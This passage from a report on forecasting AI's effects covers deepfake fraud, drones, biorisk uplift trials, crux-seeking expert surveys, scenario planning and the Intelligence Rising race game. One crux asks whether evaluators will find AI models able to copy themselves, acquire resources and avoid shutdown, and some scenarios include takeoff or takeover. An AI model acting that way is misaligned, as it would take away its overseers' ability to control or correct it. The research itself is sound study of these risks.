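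*Impersonation.* According to the report, there was no obvious reason why synthetic voices could not become indistinguishable from real ones, and chatbots might eventually pose as another person on a video call. The Wall Street Journal reported that in 2019 a British energy company lost €220,000 to a caller who sounded like the head of its parent company, and that its insurer blamed voice-imitation software. In early 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call on which the other participants were fake. This is the report's clearest success, though the video fraud came a year after the five-year deadline.

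*Drones.* Brundage and colleagues expected attackers to gain an advantage in the near term, because drones were spreading quickly while defences against them were expensive. They also expected autonomy to let individuals and small groups carry out much larger attacks. Six months later, attackers in Caracas set off two drones carrying explosives near Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but people were steering them. The war in Ukraine has since made it obvious that the report was right about the economics. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia and used them to damage bombers worth vastly more. So far, though, the report has been wrong about who would benefit most. A state's security service carried out the June 2025 attack, and there is still no publicly known case of terrorists using a swarm that chooses its own targets.

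The list included about twenty kinds of attack, so some were likely to occur even if the forecasters had no special skill. If each had a 30% chance of happening within ten years, six would happen on average, and readers would remember those six. A fair score would need a probability for each threat and a count of the ones that did not occur.

### Biology: a threshold passed early

A July 2025 study of biological risk from language models by the Forecasting Research Institute avoided much of this vagueness. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the yearly chance of a human-caused pandemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%. The institute then asked for forecasts conditional on AI reaching particular capabilities. If AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the median expert's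 answer rose to 1.5%.

Most of the forecasters thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, before the study came out. The forecasters had again greatly underestimated AI's capabilities, and the early arrival created a rare chance to test a forecast of AI's effects. If the experts were right about the consequences of reaching that level, the risk had already risen fivefold. They thought that screening orders for synthetic DNA and putting stronger safeguards on models could bring it back down to about 0.4%.

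Nobody can check those percentages directly. At 1.5% a year, the chance of ten years without such a pandemic is about 86%, and at 0.3% it is about 97%. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should still give the higher one a 47% chance after a decade without such a pandemic.

Researchers can test whether AI helps beginners do the laboratory work, which is one link in the argument. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Of these, 77 could use AI models and the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet. They attempted tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The difference was not significant.

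An AI can therefore pass a capability threshold without having the expected effect. The virology test used written questions, with the relevant details already picked out. A beginner in a lab has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it accurately, and then carry out the AI's advice by hand. The beginner can fail at any of these steps even when the AI is excellent at giving advice.

The trial was also too small to rule out a useful amount of help. If the work has five independent steps and a novice succeeds at each one 58% of the time, the chance of completing all five is 0.58⁵, or 6.6%. If AI raised the success rate at each step to 65%, that chance would rise to 11.6%. This would be a serious change if many people were trying, but a trial of this size would miss it about four times out of five. The people with AI did have higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though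 none of the differences was statistically significant.

The trial also did not study people with years of laboratory training, who may worry biosecurity experts most. They might gain more from expert troubleshooting than novices do. The trial used models from mid-2025, so the result gives only weak reassurance about the much stronger models available now.

### Deepfakes and elections

Brundage and colleagues also predicted highly realistic fake videos of state leaders and personalised disinformation aimed at voters in swing districts. By early 2024, with elections due in dozens of countries, these fears were common. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024*, based on a survey of 1,490 experts, ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the following two years. The experts rated severity and did not have to specify what would prove their ratings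 wrong.

The predicted election deepfakes did appear, but researchers who looked for a large effect on the 2024 elections did not find one. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, found that half of the cases they studied involved no intent to deceive, such as candidates using AI to translate their own speeches. They argued that the deceptive fakes would mostly have been cheap to make without AI. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year.

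These studies counted and classified fakes but did not measure votes. Meta's figure covers only what fact-checkers caught on its own platforms, and leaves out phone calls and private messages. The evidence is strong enough to reject the prediction that deepfakes would overwhelm the 2024 elections. It can't rule out that they changed a result somewhere, and in a very close local race, probably nobody would notice.

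Brundage and colleagues did better with one of the report's less famous predictions, that realistic forgeries would make it easier for people to deny genuine evidence. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to create the crowd in a real photograph of one of her rallies. This kind of denial doesn't require a fake, so a count of deepfakes would not include it.

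By the 2026 US midterms, AI had become an ordinary campaign tool. Campaigns and their supporters spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to a count that Nieman Lab reported in November. That implies spending of only about $60,000 in 2024, so a forecast based on that year's election would have been far too low. Many of the advertisements used AI in place of stock footage, but others were deceptive, including a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them did not disclose it, Fortune reported.

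It is too early to know whether any of this changed votes, but the spending shows that AI use can grow extremely quickly after a year in which little seemed to happen. The forecasters of 2018 and 2024 mostly imagined AI content coming from anonymous deceivers and foreign governments, but much of it in 2026 came from the campaigns and their known allies.

### Late or wrong?

Forecasters seem to have overestimated how soon AI would affect society while underestimating the technology. This fits the argument that people and organisations change more slowly than AI does. But the pattern is based on perhaps half a dozen famous forecasts, some of which, like Hinton's, are famous because they were wrong.

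The pattern also doesn't hold for every kind of effect. Revenue grew faster than expected and impersonation fraud arrived roughly when forecast, and neither depended on organisations changing. The most premature forecasts were of effects that required hospitals, employers or millions of voters to behave differently.

Supporters of a failed forecast can always say that the effect is just late. This was true of automated scam emails, but it becomes less plausible the longer the effect fails to appear. Suppose AI either will never displace radiologists or has a 50% chance of doing so in each decade. Someone who initially considers these two possibilities equally likely should give the second a one-in-three chance after a decade without displacement, and one in five after two decades. This assumes that the chance stays constant. If AI improves sharply in the meantime, as it has since 2016, the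 years without displacement are weaker evidence about the next decade.

Whether an early forecast does harm depends on what people do with it. A bank that read the malicious-use report in 2018 and began confirming large transfers with a second phone call would have lost a little time each year, but it would have been ready when video fakes arrived. A country that took Hinton's advice would have stopped training radiologists in 2016. Radiologists need five or six years of specialist training after medical school, so the country could not have trained replacements before the shortage began.

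## Can near-term and conditional questions stand in for distant ones?

Nobody can score a forecast about the strategic balance in 2034 until 2034, when it will be too late to use the answer. The main proposed solution is to replace the distant question with nearer ones. For example, a planner who wants to know whether AI will favour attackers in 2034 could ask how quickly hospitals will patch serious software flaws in 2028. The result would arrive in about two years, and the planner could then revise the larger forecast. This helps only if the near answer is good evidence about the distant one.

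### Six criteria for a good question

Dafoe ends his research agenda with six criteria for choosing forecasting targets. A good target is:

- *Relevant.* Reaching it should be a sign of something important, such as AI that could threaten the jobs of a large group, detect lies or speed up AI research.
- *Accurate.* If *E* is the important event happening or being close, and *Y* is reaching the target, then P(*Y* | *E*), the probability of *Y* given *E*, should be close to 1. So should P(not *Y* | not *E*). The first condition rules out missed warnings and the second rules out false alarms.
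- *Well specified.* Judges should not have to ask afterwards what the question meant.
- *Uncertain in the near term.* Forecasters learn most from events with a probability near 50%. If every target has less than a 1% chance, years can pass without teaching anyone much.
- *Informative about long-run skill.* People who forecast the target well should also be good at forecasting distant events. Dafoe thinks this is more likely when the same causes will still matter later.
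- *Jointly informative.* A set of targets should cover the different routes to the important event, and should not consist of targets that nearly always come true together.

A question from LEAP, an expert panel that began in 2025, does well on some of these and badly on others. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to predict the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competition programming. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Suppose the target is a score of 33% by 2030.

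The target is relevant because AI that programs well might help to improve AI. It was also as uncertain as possible for the median expert, who gave it even odds. It is fairly well specified because the scores are public, but the set of problems changes over time. A reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's post that the set in use had only 15 hard problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points.

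The answer came about five years early, as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the institute published the forecasts. The score was useful evidence that the experts' forecasts were too low, but much weaker evidence that AI was about to automate research. An AI that could do a researcher's job would almost certainly pass this test, so the test is unlikely to miss one, but an AI could also pass without being able to do the job. Ten months later, AI at Anthropic was still mostly assisting researchers and could not yet make the most important contributions by itself.

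A second coding test would not help much, because scores on AI tests tend to rise together. A question about chip supply would add more. Computing power and training methods affect both coding scores and the automation of research, so someone who forecasts the scores well may also forecast automation well over the long run. There is less reason to expect that person to foresee what a government will do with the technology.

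Strategic targets are usually harder to specify than test scores. Sempere reports that a fellow forecaster knows of at least five definitions of human-level AGI. One remedy is to ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers into an index, but this takes more work, and forecasters can find near-identical questions dull. Sempere also complains that organisers seldom tie AI questions to a decision. One tournament included a question on how many papers about language processing would appear online by 2030, and the answer seems unlikely to affect anyone's decisions.

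### How far one answer should move a belief

Suppose a planner thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will favour attackers in 2034. A certain indicator has an 80% chance of appearing by 2028 if that is true and a 20% chance if it is false, so it is four times as likely if the belief is true. If the indicator appears, Bayes' rule gives the updated probability:

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%

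If it does not appear, the probability falls to 0.02 / 0.74, or about 3%. Either answer would change the planner's view a good deal, so the question is a strong crux.

An indicator with a 4% chance of appearing if the belief is true and a 1% chance if it is false would also raise the planner's estimate to 31%, because the ratio is the same. But the planner would have only a 1.3% chance of seeing it, and its absence would leave the estimate at 9.7%. The coding score is more likely to be reached but is weaker evidence. If AI was certain to reach 33% when automated research was near, and had an 80% chance of reaching it when automated research was not near, a score of 33% should raise a 10% estimate that automation is near only to about 12%.

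A forecaster's current estimate must equal the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each is. Here, a 26% chance of moving to 31% and a 74% chance of moving to 2.7% average to 10%. By the same rule, someone who gives an event a 0.1% chance cannot consistently think new evidence has more than a 10% chance of raising that estimate to 1%. People with extreme views therefore can't expect the answer to any question to change their estimates much.

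### Twenty-two forecasters and a gap of 20 points

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the most thorough search for cruxes about AI so far. The search followed up the XPT, in which four months of discussion had barely changed either side's views (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 sceptics about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, worked with 11 specialists who were worried about it. The funder's staff and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the specialists.

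The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of that small movement came from outside events. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates mentioned the growing political response to AI after the release of GPT-4.

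Lack of effort probably doesn't explain this. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Academics who take part in such adversarial collaborations, in which opponents investigate their disagreement together, seem to change their minds more often. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. But most of them were arguing about evidence they could collect, whereas no one can run an experiment now to test a forecast about 2100.

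The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would resolve by 2030, and made forecasts on a few dozen. The crux that best reduced disagreement was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For each pair of one sceptic and one worried participant, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much the answer should be expected to narrow the gap between them. The table shows the pair in the middle of the range.

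| | Sceptic's estimate | Worried participant's estimate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The expected gap between the two participants once they learn the answer is about 21.5 percentage points, so the question removes about 5% of their disagreement on average. If METR does find these abilities, the gap widens, because only the worried participant changes their forecast much. The expected narrowing comes entirely from the other outcome, in which years pass without the abilities appearing and the worried participant becomes slightly less worried.

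The expected gap also depends on whose probability is used. The worried participant gives the finding a 31.5% chance, which leaves the expected gap at 22.7 points. The sceptic gives it a 15% chance, which lowers the expected gap to 20.9 points. The sceptic therefore expects the worried participant to move partly towards the sceptic's view, while the worried participant expects no change on average.

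Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median person in both groups would not change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe at all on learning whether US economic growth had averaged at least 4% a year up to 2030, or whether the government had required testing of AI systems before release. The median worried participant gave AI a 10% chance of solving new mathematical problems by 2030, and the median sceptic gave it 20%, but neither group thought this would make catastrophe much more likely. AI has since solved hundreds of open problems, which was a large surprise about capabilities, but by the forecasters' own account it should have barely narrowed their disagreement.

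Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and for the worried group, whether leading AI safety researchers would become less worried. These questions are reasonable if those people would be responding to new evidence, but they don't show a planner what evidence to look for.

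One question can sometimes settle a large disagreement about AI, although the Forecasting Research Institute suggests this is unlikely, because if such a question existed, people would already disagree less. For example, two people could agree that AI would be dangerous if it could improve itself and safe if it couldn't, and disagree only about whether it will be able to by 2030. Learning the answer would then bring them together. But the institute's 22 participants mostly disagreed about things that 2030 won't settle. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Their estimates of the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

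The low figure of 5% applies to one question at a time. The organisers didn't ask how people would update if several surprising things happened together, which could matter much more than any single answer. The participants were also very few and chosen for their extreme views, so people with moderate opinions might find better cruxes.

### Agreement about speed, disagreement about effects

Organisers can ask people to suppose that an event has happened instead of waiting for it. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a 2025 pilot survey of ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI or AI forecasting. They asked whether effective computation would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would mean progress at three times the old pace.

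The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The organisers then asked both groups to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The medians rose to 20.5% and 18%, which closed most of the gap. Supposing that AI had beaten people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, made little difference, since many forecasters already expected that to happen.

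Almost all of this convergence came from the superforecasters. Oddly, the experts barely changed their estimates on learning that AI could do a month of research, even though they were presumably worried about something like this. Perhaps they already expected it, or the median of eight people is too unstable to interpret. METR warns that the figures are fragile and the experts are unrepresentative.

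The groups disagreed far more about consequences. The organisers asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving in a single year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when asked to suppose that progress had sped up threefold, or even tenfold, so the gap did not close.

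The two groups may also have been imagining different scenarios. Most of the experts assumed that such fast progress meant AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this. Many superforecasters also thought physical limits and human intervention would prevent the extreme outcomes. So a condition about capability can get forecasters to agree on the pace of AI research while they still disagree widely about its strategic effects.

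In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists also disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI would improve.

### A near-term question that has resolved

Most of these cruxes are still open, but one near-term indicator has produced a result. In a trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory work with or without AI. Before the results were reported, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI and 12% of those without it to complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without.

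The forecasters had also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, and their median was 0.3%. When 65 of them answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the new median was 0.2%. Their answers also moved closer together, but not all of that can be attributed to the results, because they had seen one another's forecasts too. They thought a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI, and 5% without it, would imply a risk of about 0.7%.

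This indicator is better than most of the cruxes from 2023 because it measures a step on the way to the harm, produced a clear result within months, and led people to revise their forecasts in a sensible direction. Yet although the result surprised most of the forecasters, it changed the median risk estimate by only a tenth of a percentage point.

An earlier conditional forecast now looks doubtful. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert expected the yearly risk to rise fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%, if AI reached capabilities such as matching top virologists on a written test. AI had done that by April 2025, but when Parry and colleagues ran their first survey later that year, the median estimate was still 0.3%. The two groups differed, with more superforecasters in the later one, and safeguards may have improved between the surveys. Even so,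 what people say they would believe after an event may not match what forecasters believe once it happens.

### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal one

A conditional forecast gives the probability of a catastrophe in worlds where, for instance, a government has passed strict rules on AI. A minister wants to know what effect the rules would have. The forecast can be a poor guide to that effect, because governments are more likely to pass strict rules when AI looks dangerous.

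Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out dangerous or mild, and strict rules halve the risk of catastrophe either way.

| | Dangerous AI | Mild AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government passes strict rules | 80% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe without the rules | 20% | 2% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the rules | 10% | 1% |

Strict rules halve the risk, but most worlds with them have dangerous AI, so the overall risk in those worlds is 9%. Most worlds without the rules have mild AI, and their overall risk is about 5%. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but a minister who treated them as advice would abolish the rules.

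Rosenberg and colleagues think most of their participants answered in this way, treating each event as evidence about the world rather than as a cause. One worried participant said that a year of economic growth above 15% would lower their estimate of the risk of catastrophe. They thought growth that fast would mean extremely powerful AI had arrived and humanity had survived the year.

Organisers could ask for a causal estimate by telling forecasters to imagine that a coin toss decided whether the government passed the rules. No one could score most of the answers, because governments don't pass laws at random. Even ordinary conditional questions are difficult to score. If the government passes the rules, nobody can check the forecast for a world without them. And if a condition has only a 1% chance of being met, organisers will have to cancel about 99 such questions for each one they can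 score.

The laboratory trial avoided this problem by assigning people to the AI group at random, so it could measure AI's effect on novices. The forecasters still had to rely on judgment to estimate how much an extra skilled novice adds to the risk of an epidemic, which the trial could not measure.

### Accurate in the short run, right in the long run?

Even when the answers to near-term questions reveal little about the distant future, they could show which forecasters to trust, but so far they haven't. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared XPT forecasters' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their views on the main threats to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of forecasters was not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate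 quarter.

This seriously weakens the case for picking the best short-term forecasters and adopting their views about 2100, but it doesn't show that short-run skill is irrelevant. The groups in the tournament barely differed in accuracy, so chance may account for much of the difference between individual scores. If only a tenth of the variation in scores reflected real skill, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and views on risk would appear as about 0.13, which would probably be too small to detect in a sample of 169 people.

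On the four AI questions, the domain experts did better than the superforecasters. The AI experts were also more worried, with a median forecast of 3% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% among superforecasters. But the four results amount to little more than one success, and accurately forecasting how quickly AI will learn mathematics does not guarantee an accurate forecast of whether it will kill everyone. The eight-year questions that resolve in 2030 will better test whether accuracy on near-term questions carries over to distant ones.

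### Asking what the panel will say

Some questions have no objective answer even after their date has passed. For LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. People may well disagree in 2030 about which came closest. So that it could score the forecasts, the institute asked forecasters what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The experts' averages, 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, are therefore predicted shares of the panel's vote.

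The institute first reported these shares as probabilities, but people with completely different beliefs can predict the same share. Suppose three forecasters all say that 25% of the panel will choose "rapid":

- The first thinks there is a 25% chance of rapid progress, and that the whole panel will recognise it if it happens.
- The second thinks there is a 20% chance. If it happens, 85% of the panel will say so, and if it doesn't, 10% will say so anyway. The expected share is 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 10% = 25%.
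- The third is sure that progress won't be rapid, but thinks a quarter of the panel are enthusiasts who will choose "rapid" whatever happens.

The second forecaster's best answer depends on the scoring rule. The institute uses squared error, so the best answer is 25%, the forecaster's average estimate. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be 10%, the share the forecaster thinks most likely.

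Some panellists had probably misread the question too, and correcting the report could not fix their answers. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to answering as if the question had asked for a probability. The error affected one of the 18 questions in the first reports, but that question was the closest to what most readers wanted to know.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked for probabilities directly in its survey of economists. They gave a 47% chance that the moderate scenario would be the closest match in 2030 and a 14% chance that the rapid one would. LEAP's experts answered a different question, so we can't conclude from these figures that economists are more sceptical than they are. The rapid scenario also only has to fit better than the other two, so 14% is not the probability that everything in it will happen.

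A direct question reveals what people believe, but the answers are hard to score. One of the readers who found the error suggested also asking about the panel's vote, which is easy to score but doesn't reveal what each person believes.

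## What do scenarios and simulation games offer when probabilities are unreliable?

Planners can explore AI's effects without estimating how likely each one is. One way is to write several scenarios, each a detailed account of one possible future, and ask how a policy would fare in each. Another is to have people play the governments and companies involved and see what they do. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, from the research group Convergence Analysis, recommends scenario planning as a complement to forecasting, because neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods have produced reliable predictions.

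### Choosing a few futures from millions

A common way to build scenarios is *morphological analysis*. Planners choose variables that are important and uncertain, such as how fast AI improves, and give each a few possible values. Every combination of values is a candidate future. Planners discard the inconsistent combinations and turn a few of the rest into stories.

Ten variables with five values each produce 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible futures. Planners can catch many contradictions by looking at two variables at a time. For example, AI progress can't stop in 2027 if AI automates all research in 2029. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so experts need to make only 1,125 judgements. Ruling out one in ten of these combinations, spread evenly across the pairs, leaves about 85,000 futures, and ruling out one in five leaves about 400. Experts can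 then rate the remaining futures, or software can group those that differ in only one or two variables and keep one from each group.

Published sets of AI scenarios start with far fewer combinations.

| Set | Variables | Values for each | Combinations | Final scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, first set | 5 | 2 | 32 | 5 |
| Centre for Future Generations | 9 | 2 | 512 | 5, with several endings |
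| UK government, 2026 update | 6 | 5 | 15,625 | 5 |

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes how more than 70 experts helped develop the first set of scenarios. Officials chose five uncertainties and defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 possible combinations. Removing the incoherent ones left 13, and experts voted for the five they thought most varied and informative. The 2026 update made job losses a separate variable from adoption, because people could use AI widely without losing their jobs.

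The UK scenarios leave out any response by the British government, so officials can add a policy and think through the result. A retraining scheme would probably do well in the Augmented Growth scenario, where AI creates many new jobs. In Transformation Economy, AI pushes people out of most tasks and the profits go largely overseas, so retrained workers might find few jobs and the government might struggle to pay for the scheme. Officials can compare the two and learn that the scheme depends on new jobs appearing, even if they don't know which scenario is more likely. But they would need some idea of the odds to decide how much to spend on the scheme, and the office says those are outside the project's scope.

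### How one think tank got from 512 combinations to five stories

The set in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* is useful to examine because the centre, a European think tank, published its method in detail. It listed 25 factors and kept nine, each with a yes-or-no answer:

- AI agents can reliably do routine office tasks.
- AI can speed up AI research at least threefold.
- Guardrails prevent large-scale misuse.
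- Developers know how to make very capable AI share their goals.
- The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.
- One developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors.
- Anyone can download a very powerful model.
- The American and Chinese governments have both launched huge projects to win the race.
- At least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have agreed binding limits on AI development.

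The Centre for Future Generations left out factors that it saw mainly as causes or consequences of these nine. It left out decisive strategic advantage, for example, as a consequence that superintelligent AI would probably make possible. Its method therefore did not separately compare a future in which such AI defeats nuclear deterrence with one in which deterrence survives, although this difference may matter most to a defence ministry.

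The centre used four rules to cut down the 512 combinations. It ruled out a government arms race unless AI could speed up AI research threefold. It ruled out futures with both a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead, unless there was an international agreement. It also ruled out futures where powerful models could be downloaded but nobody misused them on a large scale. Finally, it ignored the question of AI's goals in futures where AI could not greatly speed up research.

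On their own, these rules would leave 210 combinations. Staff made most of the remaining cuts, to about ten storylines, by judging which futures were similar and which mattered most to policymakers. The rules are debatable too. Governments could start an arms race because of what they expect AI to do, long before it can do it. Read literally, the second rule also excludes a Chinese developer that is more than a year ahead when there is no agreement. The centre accepts that powerful downloadable models might not lead to large-scale misuse, but it left out that possibility because misuse is more relevant to policy. So the number of scenarios that end badly isn't evidence of how likely a bad ending is.

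Yes-or-no variables also do not record changes of degree. For example, the 1.7-fold speed-up that forecasters inferred from METR's study of Anthropic would count the same as no speed-up.

Twenty outside experts then commented on the drafts. The centre had assumed that an arms race would lead to war, but some reviewers thought a long standoff was plausible, so the centre wrote both endings. The reviewers included Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Tom Davidson, whose forecasts are discussed earlier in this report, so agreement between these scenarios and those forecasts only weakly confirms either. The five final scenarios are a plateau in AI progress, domination by a few companies, international diplomacy after a serious accident, an arms race and a rapid takeoff.

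The centre considered giving likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to take each future seriously. Readers will probably assign their own anyway, and they can easily assume each of the five scenarios has a 20% chance.

In *Driving in the Dark*, a report on defence planning, Danzig (2011) supports using several scenarios but cites a warning from RAND analysts that any small set of scenarios drawn from a complex future is arbitrary. Those analysts used software to generate thousands or millions of scenarios and looked for strategies that did reasonably well in most of them. This reduces the risk of overlooking a troublesome future, but the software can vary only the factors its designers thought to include.

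### Playing out an AI race

*Intelligence Rising* is a game about a race to build extremely powerful AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Eight to 12 people usually play in four teams, two representing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. A game takes just under five hours on average.

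In each turn, a team can take two policy actions, such as passing a law or spying on a rival, and divides its research effort between AI projects. Teams choose without seeing one another's choices and can keep some of their own secret. A facilitator then decides what happens based on each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic strength, and sometimes rolls dice. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes an early version in which each turn covered one or two years and a whole game covered four to 16 years.

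Some evidence suggests that role-play can improve forecasts. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who asked people to predict decisions in real conflicts. Experts and novices both did very badly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position. Groups that acted out the roles and interacted with one another were much more accurate. But predicting one decision in a well-defined dispute is much easier than predicting a decade of decisions about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

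The organisers of *Intelligence Rising* report several patterns:

- In almost every game, the facilitator gave the team about to deploy the most powerful AI a chance to delay for safety reasons. No team took it.
- Teams very often stole one another's AI models or research secrets, and the victims sometimes found out only near the end.
- Companies usually sided with their home governments, and the side that was losing often used force to stop the other from deploying its AI. A few games included nuclear attacks.
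- In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan, mainly to gain control of its chip factories.
- Building up cyber forces was often more destabilising than building up conventional ones, perhaps because teams could do it in secret.

Game outcomes are weak evidence about the world because they partly reflect the rules. The last pattern, that cyber forces were easy to hide, is a claim about a strategic property, but it arose partly because the rules let teams hide them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that government policy was slow and reactive, but each team could take only two policy actions per turn. The three facilitators designed the game, decided what each action achieved and wrote the paper. They filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games, so they relied on memory for much of the rest.

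The players weren't typical of the people they represented either. About half the games took place in Britain and none in China. Five were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. Players tended to portray China as at least as careful about safety as the United States. This is better evidence of how mostly Western players imagine Chinese officials than of what those officials would do.

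If the games were independent, 43 games without a delay would suggest that fewer than about 7% of such teams would choose to delay. But real leaders would have far more to lose than players who know the game ends that afternoon.

The game also left out important actors. Start-ups appeared only as occasional shocks, although smaller companies such as OpenAI led much of the real progress. But the designers had made AI improve faster in the game than they themselves expected, to surprise the players, and that pace turned out to be more accurate than their forecasts.

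Games are better at finding possibilities than at measuring how likely they are. A planner who loses a game because a rival stole their AI learns to ask what would happen to their real plan after a theft. A single game can teach this, but playing many more wouldn't show how often real thefts will happen.

### Does detail mislead?

Playing the game also made its organisers, Gruetzemacher and colleagues, much more worried that an AI race could cause a war, and more willing to accept China winning the race if an agreement protected Western countries' independence. They may be right, but playing through a scenario can persuade people even if the scenario is unlikely.

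Each detail added to a written scenario makes the whole story less likely. If a scenario has 20 details and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance that they all come true is about 12%. Yet the details also make the story easier to picture, and people tend to judge easily imagined events as more likely, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic.

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* acknowledges this problem, which affects the project's own *AI 2027*. It adds that writing a scenario can make authors more confident while they are still confused about the parts they skipped. Readers also can't tell which details the authors are sure of. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord predicts that some people will dismiss the *AI 2027* team if 2027 passes quietly, although the team meant the year as an illustration.

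The main argument for specific scenarios is that people can check them and use them to find gaps in plans. When the AI Futures Project was writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, it realised that neither country could verify that the other had stopped, because much of the technology for this didn't exist. Earlier in the story, the group added a crash programme to develop that technology. It also changed its real policy priorities. The phrase "negotiate a pause" alone would not have shown the gap so clearly.

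Another of its examples is the goal of beating China to AGI. Someone who writes down what happens next has to decide what the United States would do with a one-year lead. It could sabotage Chinese AI projects, sell China access to its own AI, or do nothing until China catches up. These choices have very different consequences, and someone whose only plan is to "win the race" hasn't chosen between them.

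The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses four scenarios to identify about 400 research questions. In one scenario, countries slow AI development by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. This might work only if security is strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing the AI but weak enough for rival governments to monitor and sabotage the projects. Anyone proposing this kind of deterrence has to explain how security could stay within that range.

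None of these gaps depends on the scenario being likely. A plan for a pause needs some method of verification whether the chance of a pause is 5% or 50%. Likelihood does matter when deciding which gaps to fix first. Authors can choose scenarios that favour their preferred policy. The institute considers three of its four scenarios unacceptably dangerous, and the fourth is the worldwide halt it recommends.

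The AI Futures Project treats a plausible success story as a minimum requirement for a policy, but not as proof that the policy is good. The project has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which aims to delay superintelligence. According to Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040*, Kokotajlo has already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

### Planning for more than one date

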